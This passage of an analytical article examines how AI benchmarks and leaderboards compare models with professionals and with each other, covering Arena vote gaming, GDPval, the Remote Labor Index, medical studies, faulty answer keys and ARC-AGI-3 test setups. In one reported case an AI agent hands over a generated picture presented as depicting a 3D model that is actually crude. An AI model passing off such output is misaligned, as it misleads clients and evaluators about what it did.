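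### Private tests and pleasing answers

Companies can also improve a rating without improving the model much. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the most detailed criticism of Arena, found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points.

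The same study found that the data from the votes was distributed unevenly. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 30%. Developers can use this data to train their models to win more votes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the resulting risk as overfitting, meaning that a model may specialise in the formats and subjects that are popular on the leaderboard.

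Arena's operators disputed the charge of unfairness. They said that any developer could test as many versions as it liked, that they had published this policy in 2024, and that private tests help developers learn which version people prefer. They also objected to the simulation.

Who is right depends on why the versions score differently. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. If the scores differ because people really like some versions better, publishing the best one is no more misleading than a restaurant serving its best recipe. If the differences are mostly luck, the gain isn't real, but it should fade as new votes come in after the release. With thousands of votes per version, luck alone would produce a much smaller spread,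 so the simulated 100-point gain seems too large to be luck, though it is plausible for a developer that tries ten quite different styles.

Llama 4 shows that style can greatly affect a model's ranking. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, it cited a second place on Arena, achieved by an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked around 32nd when Arena added it.

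The operators had already begun correcting for style in August 2024. They added the length of each answer and its formatting (headings, lists and bold type) to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which then estimates how often a model would win if both answers looked alike. Length had the largest effect. Some small models with long, well-formatted answers fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction is useful, but it covers only features that a program can count, so it misses flattery and a confident tone. It may also penalise an answer that is longer because it contains more.

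A more recent example is AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of a model released in November 2026, lists two scores for the test, a percentage on a marking scheme and an Elo rating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are almost level on the marking scheme, with 61.2% and 61.5%, but Opus leads by 131 Elo points, so it should win about 68% of direct comparisons. Opus also has a slightly higher Elo rating than Fable 5.2, which scores 66.1% on the marking scheme. The two scores measure different things, and the comparisons may pick up something valuable that the marking scheme misses.

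### Professionals as judges

Professionals can assess work that the public can't, and they can compare it with work by a person. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, including editors, real estate brokers, compliance officers and shipping clerks. The selection favoured occupations that account for the most wages and consist mainly of computer work.

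People with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and an expert's finished work, which would typically take about seven hours. OpenAI has released 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. Other professionals in the same occupation see the request, the expert's work and the AI's work, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good.

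Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, from September 2025. Graders judged its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By April 2026 the highest score had risen to 84.9%, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* also lists 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

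These seem to be the latest official scores for leading models, as OpenAI listed none when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, runs its own adaptation of GDPval with Elo ratings. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would be expected to win about 44% of their comparisons. Astra may have scored lower simply because it did less work, taking 24 steps per task compared with Sol's 45.

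The graders' disagreements limit what GDPval can measure. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two human graders agreed about 71% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no ties and that each grader independently picks the better work with the same probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

and $q$ is about 0.82. With graders like these, a system whose work was better than the expert's every time would win only 82% of comparisons. The real ceiling is probably higher, because graders disagree most about close cases and because OpenAI's headline figure includes ties. Still, a score of 85% leaves little room for a much better system to distinguish itself.

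Presentation may also affect the graders' choices. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain-text tasks, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 won 22% of the plain-text tasks. Graders may have given Claude credit for attractive layout, which plain text doesn't allow. Alternatively, the plain-text tasks may have been harder, or the experts may have done them better. The win rates alone can't separate these explanations.

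Another way to check a benchmark is to see whether people use a model more when its score rises. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with changes in business customers' use of OpenAI's most advanced models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that use tended to grow faster in departments whose type of work showed larger gains, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. Benchmark gains would account for about 12% of the variation in growth. With so few departments, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the result is at most a hint that GDPval measures something customers notice.

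### The Remote Labor Index

Another test uses nearly the same question for different work, and its scores have been much lower. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less and half cost $200 or less.

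For each project in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered. They decide by majority whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Now, just over a year after the index appeared, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (about 99 projects), 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

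Some of this increase comes from better test setups. In the original test, agents could spend up to $30 on a project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the setup for the July results, which gave agents a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, up to 24 hours per project, and a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The new setup also included a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would until the first agent had fixed it. These changes bring the test closer to how people use the models, but make it hard to tell how much the models themselves improved.

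GPT-5.5 has taken both tests, so it shows how much the choice of work matters.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | professionals' write-ups of their own work | freelancers' commissioned projects |
| Average human working time | about 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical results | documents, spreadsheets, slides | also 3D models, building plans, video and audio |
| Judges | members of the same occupation | trained evaluators |
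| Share in which GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the person | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The kind of work is probably a better explanation than project length, since the Center for AI Safety found that models' success does not fall as projects get longer. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate design or video software and to check the result by eye or ear. Among the early failures, 46% involved amateurish quality, 36% incomplete work, 18% broken or wrong files, and 15% inconsistencies such as a house that changed shape between two views (some projects failed in several ways). Successes were concentrated in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval. Report writing is the part of the index that most resembles GDPval.

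Both tests cover less than a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files. Brand and Burnham expect scores to rise along with practical usefulness, but a perfect score wouldn't mean that a system could replace a professional entirely. Epoch has since tried six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

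The score that would show parity with the freelancers is unknown, because the index doesn't have a second freelancer do each project. A second freelancer as good as the first would produce the better work about as often, and so would match or beat the first on 50% of projects plus half the share of ties. Parity could therefore be anywhere from 50%, if there were no ties, to 100%, if evaluators considered every pair equally good. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is below that range, so it is not yet at parity with these freelancers, but the gap could be quite small or very large. For the same reason, the score doesn't show that the model fails on 58.7% of projects that a professional would complete successfully. Having a second freelancer do a few dozen of the projects would show how large the gap is.

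The evaluators' reported agreement of 94.4% is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every project failed when the index began. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. At a pass rate of 41%, they would agree on only 52%, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative.

The Center for AI Safety has tried to save money by using an AI agent as the judge. It set the threshold so that the agent passed about the same share of the older models' projects as people did (3.3%). On two newer models, the agent was more lenient than people. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly.

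One project shows how an automated judge can go wrong. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D model and an attractive picture that was supposed to show it. But GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice, but today's agents aren't good at using 3D software. The automated judge missed flaws in the newer models' work and so overestimated them, whereas Arena's voters may underestimate a model's lead because they can't see what makes its answers better.

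### Comparisons with doctors

Some of the most careful comparisons between AI and professionals come from medicine. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Most doctors would look such cases up or refer them to a specialist, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with doctors in ordinary practice.

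A 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues includes a comparison closer to practice. Physicians and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients, using the information available when the patients arrived. Other physicians then graded the diagnoses without knowing where each came from. The model's diagnoses were correct or very close in 67.1% of cases (51 patients) and the physicians' in 55.3% (42 patients). If the two sets of diagnoses are treated as independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The result is good evidence that o1 was at least roughly as good as these physicians at this task, but much weaker evidence that it was better.

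The study covered only written information. A doctor in an emergency room can also see that a patient is grey and sweating.

Brodeur's is one of eight comparisons listed in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*. AI scored higher in all eight. Liévin and colleagues found the largest gap in the treatment of simulated patients. They had actors play patients over several visits, and 95% of the AI's plans for the first visit were appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'. The physicians had to communicate by text chat, which they weren't used to. Most of the other studies also relied on actors or tidy written cases, and according to the supplement, they don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

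*Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (GMJ News, 2026) describes a comment that calls for standardised tests of medical AI before hospitals use it, based on clinical tasks as complex as real practice. One reason is that a good average can hide dangerous mistakes. The supplement cites a study of 31 language models whose recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. In that study, a model's safety was only moderately related to its scores on tests of medical knowledge.

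A test of superintelligence would also need stronger comparison groups. The eight studies mostly used internists, emergency physicians and family doctors, in groups of ten to somewhat over a hundred. Those groups are suitable for testing whether AI can do a general physician's work. A test of whether AI exceeds the best doctors should, for example, give a difficult heart case to leading cardiologists who have their usual tests and colleagues available. None of the eight studies made that comparison.

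In *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), 12 physicians rated answers to clinical questions without knowing which system had written them, and general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 did better than two products made for clinicians. The result can help a hospital choose software. But because the physicians only judged the answers, the ratings, like those in Arena, compare AI systems with one another and not with doctors.

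### What a win rate shows

A system exactly as good as the professionals it is compared with would beat a single submission half the time, but it would beat the best of ten submissions only one time in eleven. A 50% win rate in GDPval therefore indicates parity with the professionals who supplied the work. The system could be competent or expert-level, depending on how good those professionals are, but the win rate is not evidence that it is better than the best professionals.

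GPT-5.5's 84.9% includes ties. As with the freelancers, if it were only on par with the professionals, it would win as often as it lost, and graders would have had to declare about 70% of comparisons ties. That seems unlikely, so by the graders' standards GPT-5.5 is probably better at these tasks than the average professional who wrote them.

A system that beats most professionals may still be worse than the best of them. Suppose there are no ties and a system wins 85% of its comparisons. It might lose 15% of the time to every professional, including the best, or it might always beat 85% of professionals and always lose to the other 15%. In the first case it is superhuman at these tasks, and in the second it is very good but many professionals are better. Because GDPval compares each answer with one expert's work, the overall win rate is the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart,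 evaluators would have to identify the strongest professionals, have them do many of the tasks, and calculate the system's win rate against them alone.

Even that would depend on judges who can recognise exceptional work. So far the voters in the example either saw which answer was better or guessed, but judges can also mistake a better answer for a worse one. A correct diagnosis may seem far-fetched to a doctor who has never seen the disease, and a short proof may look incomplete to someone who doesn't see why a step is obvious. Suppose voters recognise the better answer in 20% of cases, get it backwards in 10% and guess in the remaining 70%. The system that deserves to win 90% of comparisons now wins

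$$0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.54$$

and its 382-point lead shrinks to about 28. If voters got the answer backwards as often as they recognised it, the two systems would appear equal, and if they did so more often, the better system would rank lower. Unlike guessing, this kind of error can reverse the order, and additional votes would only make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

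In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one commentator thought it was a mistake. A panel of experts voting on that move alone might well have preferred a more conventional one. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

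## Tests with fixed answers

A test with fixed answers doesn't need a panel of judges, because its authors decide in advance which answers are right. A correct answer earns the mark even if it looks as strange as AlphaGo's 37th move. But the mark is unreliable if the question is flawed or the recorded answer is wrong.

### From answers to a score

A benchmark of this kind consists of questions, an answer key and a grader. The grader is either a program that applies matching rules or a language model that checks whether an answer means the same thing as the one in the key. The score is the share of answers the grader accepts. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, evaluators often ask it several times. With four attempts per question, they report either mean@4, the average accuracy across attempts, or pass@4, the share of questions the model gets right at least once.

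A question separates two systems only if one gets it right and the other doesn't. A benchmark therefore stops separating them if its questions are too easy for both, if its answer key is wrong, or if the answers have leaked into the weaker system's training data.

Suppose a test has 200 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them (5%). One system errs on 3% of the sound questions and another on 0.1%. If neither happens to give any of the key's wrong answers, their expected scores are

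$$0.95 \times 0.97 = 92.15\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 \times 0.999 = 94.9\%$$

The lead is 2.75 points. The standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ questions is about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, and the standard error of the difference between these two scores is about 2.5 points, so chance could easily produce a lead of this size. Yet one system errs thirty times as often as the other. On 100 such tasks a month, it would make three mistakes a month, while the other would make about one a year.

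Comparing two systems question by question takes a shorter test than comparing their totals. Both systems lose the same number of points on the ten bad questions. On the other 190, the weaker system makes about six mistakes and the stronger one probably makes none. Six differences in the same direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Someone who sees only the two totals would need a test of about 640 questions before the lead reached two standard errors.

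A score above 95% on this test would be suspicious, because a system can reach it only by giving some of the key's wrong answers. The system might make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or it might have seen the key.

### Saturation

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described three benchmarks as saturated, with scores from 98% to 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how common saturation is. It compares 60 text-only benchmarks on 14 properties related to saturation, such as age, size, language and who wrote the questions.

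They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but well below the ceiling, they call it stagnated, since better models may spread out again. To measure this, they compare the best score $s_1$ with the fifth best $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

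The index $S$ is 1 if the five best models tie, and it approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more.

"Nearly half" is a rough figure, for two reasons. First, the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark where five models tie at 30% looks just as saturated as one where they tie at 99%, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Second, when they calculate the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate, which makes small differences look less certain. If the two systems in the example above were first and fifth on a leaderboard, the index would be 0.91 ("very high"), but with the real number of questions it would be 0.28 ("low"). When Akhtar and colleagues used the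 real numbers of questions on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the share.

Age and size predicted saturation best. The saturated share rises from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those older than five years, although the trend in the index is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index, but using more questions is still good advice for test designers. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as those with open answers.

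Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of comparable age, although crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which may explain part of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as examples that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. The first version of ARC-AGI has since become saturated, with ten 2026 entries in ARC Prize's *Results* all scoring exactly 98.5%. Expert authorship probably delays saturation, perhaps by a few years, but doesn't prevent it.

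### Leaked questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises a score without making the model better at new problems. Suppose two systems solve 60% and 80% of new questions. If half the test leaked into the weaker system's training data and it memorized the answers, it scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 80\%$, the same as the stronger system.

Questions from public tests can leak into training data because models learn from text on the internet, where people copy and discuss them. Of the 60 benchmarks above, 40 have documented faults, including leaks, wrong answers and ambiguous questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Akhtar and colleagues also cite OpenAI's conclusion that scores on it increasingly reflect whether a model trained on the projects the bugs came from.

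The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, for instance, reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). However, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If one more of those four became saturated, the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would rise by 25 percentage points.

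Their conclusion is still plausible, because secrecy prevents leaks but doesn't stop models from improving. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. A secret test can therefore saturate as quickly as a public one, but its scores are more likely to reflect ability.

### How a wrong key can hide ability

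Low scores can mislead too. Physicists suspected this when models they found useful did badly on physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale University, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the failures on six such benchmarks.

Three of the six (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) draw on existing exercises and exams, which may have leaked. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of graduate-level questions from many academic fields. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt covers research-level problems from most areas of physics. The study used only text questions with a definite final answer.

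The physicists gave each failure one of three labels. A *model error* means the question and answer key were sound and the model was wrong. A *grader error* means the model's answer was right but the grader rejected it. A *benchmark error* means the question or the key was defective.

For four of the benchmarks (all except CMT-Benchmark and CritPt), reviewers examined the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, had failed on every attempt. They attributed 143 of the failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model.

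Some of these faults are easy to see. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but it got no marks because the grader compares how expressions are written. A question in PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron was in flight without giving a distance or a speed. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, so the key's answer of $-\sqrt{2}$ must be wrong. Whoever wrote it had the right formula but made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. The correct answer is $2-\sqrt{2}$, which the model gave.

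Other cases required judgment. Two reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 questions and agreed on 71% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, which doesn't change how many failures count against the model. Even if every disputed case that might have been a model error is counted as one, the model would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%. However, the reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI, which could have swayed both of them in the same direction.

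The physicists then repaired or removed the defective questions and tested the models again. These are the results for the benchmarks that experts wrote:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.6% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
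| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

All the scores are averages over four attempts, except that the original CritPt scores come from Artificial Analysis and average five.

The three similar increases have different causes. On HLE-Physics, reviewers removed 86 defective questions and repaired none. GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 96 right out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so almost the whole increase comes from having fewer questions. The selection also favoured the model. Reviewers looked for defects only among the 98 questions it had failed, so they kept all of the other 104, for which the grader had accepted its answer at least once. Those 104 make up 90% of the corrected test. A high score on questions that a model has already got right mostly measures consistency. The selection did not depend on Claude Fable 5's answers, and that model's score rose almost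 as much, but questions that one leading model can solve are probably easier for the others too. A fairer correction would also have checked a random sample of the accepted answers.

At least 86 of the original test's 202 physics questions are defective, so a physicist who made no mistakes would score no more than about 57% unless they happened to reproduce the errors in the key. A model that scored 47% may therefore have been close to that maximum. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

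CMT-Benchmark gives much better evidence that the models' ability had been underestimated. Reviewers examined all 50 questions, regardless of how the model had answered, and found defects in 30. They repaired 29, usually by correcting the answer key or stating a missing assumption, and dropped one. The grader did not change. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from about 30 right answers to about 43, which dropping a question cannot explain.

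Defective questions explain little of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's published CritPt score of 32.3% and its score in the physicists' review. The physicists had the expertise to review 56 of the 70 challenges. They found defects in 21, repaired 19 and dropped two. Before any repairs, the model scored 82.6% on those 56 when the physicists used their own answers and grading procedure. The repairs added only about five points. The 14 challenges they left out can't explain the gap either, because if the model had failed all of them, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the published score. Most of the difference must come from the official key or the official grading. It is hard to say which, because the official solutions are not public.

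The corrected CritPt score also depends on the reviewers' solutions. One specialist checked each problem, and specialists could use AI tools as long as they verified the result themselves. If any specialist relied too heavily on a model, the new answer key would contain the model's mistakes. Anthropic's separate correction of CritPt makes this less worrying. It fixed 31 problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%, although the questions, grader and model all differed from the Yale group's.

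A faulty test can also make models look closer in ability than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points on the original CritPt and by 33 on the corrected one. GPT-5.6 Sol could use software tools in the corrected run and Gemini could not, which may explain part of the wider gap. But a grader that rejects a large share of both models' correct answers will also shrink the lead of the model with more correct answers.

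The remaining mistakes often come from misreading the question. In all four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. On other problems, it overlooked a special case that the question allowed.

Ansari and colleagues caution that the scores before and after correction cover partly different questions, and that the repairs involved judgment. More importantly, the problems have known answers and resemble a graduate problem set more than research. The researchers also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, but the agents did not fully solve any of them. Scores near 90% are good evidence that the best models can solve well-posed physics problems at expert level, but they can't show that a model does better than the experts who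 wrote the questions.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

In ARC-AGI-3, the game registers whether the player has completed a level, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. Its scores have instead varied with the test setup (the tools, instructions, memory and computing budget that a model has during the test).

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trying actions. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, 55 for official testing and 55 for competitions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported in March that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored below 1%.

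In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the company thought the score was too low. After every action, the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game and its plan again before each move. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup deleted the oldest part.

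OpenAI changed two settings to match its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. (GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the hidden games, 7.8%, is lower than the 13.3% it got on the public ones in the official setup. A gap like this can be a sign of contamination, but the hidden games may simply be harder.)

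The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results for both kinds of setup. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The adapted setup uses the memory features designed by each model's developer.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best models | below 1% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, run by OpenAI) |
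| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures are ARC Prize's, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup. In the adapted setup, the lowest score is 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none".

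In the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6, which came out two months earlier. ARC Prize's results table makes the improvement look like 92 points, because it lists 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 without saying which setup each score came from. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* understates the new model's contribution, at least in its headline. (A harness is the software around a model.) The adapted setup accounts for the last 37 points of Astra's score. But similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, and that was on the public games, so the new model must have contributed a great deal.

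Which setup is fairer depends on the claim. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a way to compare models without settings specific to one developer. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models. The adapted setup seems better for comparing a model with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own programs, and for one maze game it built a path-finder and a tool that predicted where the guards would move. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so this setup would tilt the comparison towards the model, and ARC Prize treats its results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

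Cost differs too. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if it played each of the 55 official games once. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### What a perfect score proves

To see what 100% means on ARC-AGI-3, one has to look at the scoring formula, which *Schema* (2026) sets out. Later levels count for more: in a game with $L$ levels, level $l$ has the weight $w_l = l/(1+2+\dots+L)$. A player who completes the first $k$ levels gets

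$$\text{score} = \min\left(\sum_{l \le k} w_l e_l,\; \sum_{l \le k} w_l\right), \qquad e_l = \min\left((h_l/a_l)^2,\; 1.15\right)$$

Here $a_l$ is the number of actions the player used on level $l$ and $h_l$ is the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed the level. In a game with five levels, a player who completes only the first three at the baseline pace gets $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$. A player who completes all five gets 25% if they use twice as many actions as the baseline, and 100% if they use half as many or a tenth as many.

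A perfect score therefore means finishing every level at least about as efficiently as the typical person who managed it. That is well above the average player, whom OpenAI estimates at 48% on the public games, and probably below the best players, though the score can't show how far below. In the adapted setup with maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 52% fewer per level on average. This makes it superhuman compared with the median successful player, but doesn't show whether it would beat the best of the 500, let alone someone who had practised such games for years. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

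On other tests, a careful person can score close to the maximum. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who took the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI test scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. A superhuman system could beat them by only two or three percentage points, so its score could show almost none of its extra ability.

No individual knows enough fields to get a perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam. But someone wrote each question and knew the answer, or thought they did, so a system that got every sound question right would only have matched the specialists who wrote the questions in each field.

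A perfect score also has a margin of error. A system that errs on 1.5% of questions has about a 5% chance of getting 200 in a row right, so a perfect score on 200 questions can't rule out an error rate just under 1.5%. It would take thousands of questions to show that a system errs only once in a thousand.

A fixed-answer test can measure ability beyond the best human's only if the people who write it can construct an answer that nobody could find. This is possible in a few areas. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product. If the primes are large enough, no person could find them by hand, so a system that could would be superhuman at that task, and the answer key would certainly be right. It is much harder to see how anyone could write such a question about contract law or a patient's symptoms.

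## How people score on the same tests

A benchmark score supports the claim that a model outperforms people only if people have taken the same test, and the claim is only as reliable as the human score. The testers must decide whom to recruit and how many, what to pay them, how much time and which tools to give them, and how to combine their answers into one number. Each of these choices can change the human score by more than a model's lead.

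The last choice is the easiest to overlook. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a test's yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%. If the testers take a majority vote on each question instead, the group scores

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

Five equally able people would still get different scores on a 100-question test by luck, and the highest would be about 85%. A model that scores 90% therefore scores higher than the average person and the top scorer, but lower than the group's vote.

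A looser rule counts a task as solved if one or two people in a group solved it. The puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 has a listed human score of 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, this means only that at least two people solved at least part of each task, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. The post's author knows of no individual who has scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems. If nine people each had a 60% chance of solving every task, two or more of them would succeed on 99.6% of tasks. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0% on this test, which is below the listed human score but may well be above every individual's score.

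Pooling helps only if people make different mistakes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which version of a web page had done better in a real experiment. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 cases out of 50. The experts agreed with one another far more than with the outcomes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers, $n$ experts are worth about

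$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{15}{1 + 14 \times 0.54} \approx 1.8$$

independent ones. A coin would have done as well as this panel, so a system could beat it without being much good at the task.

### Early claims about reading

Language models first "surpassed humans" on tests of reading several years before they could hold a useful conversation. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks from 2019, the human baseline had dropped to eighth place on the leaderboard by 2023, and on SQuAD2.0, a test of questions about Wikipedia articles, it was thirtieth. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked up how the human scores had come about. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

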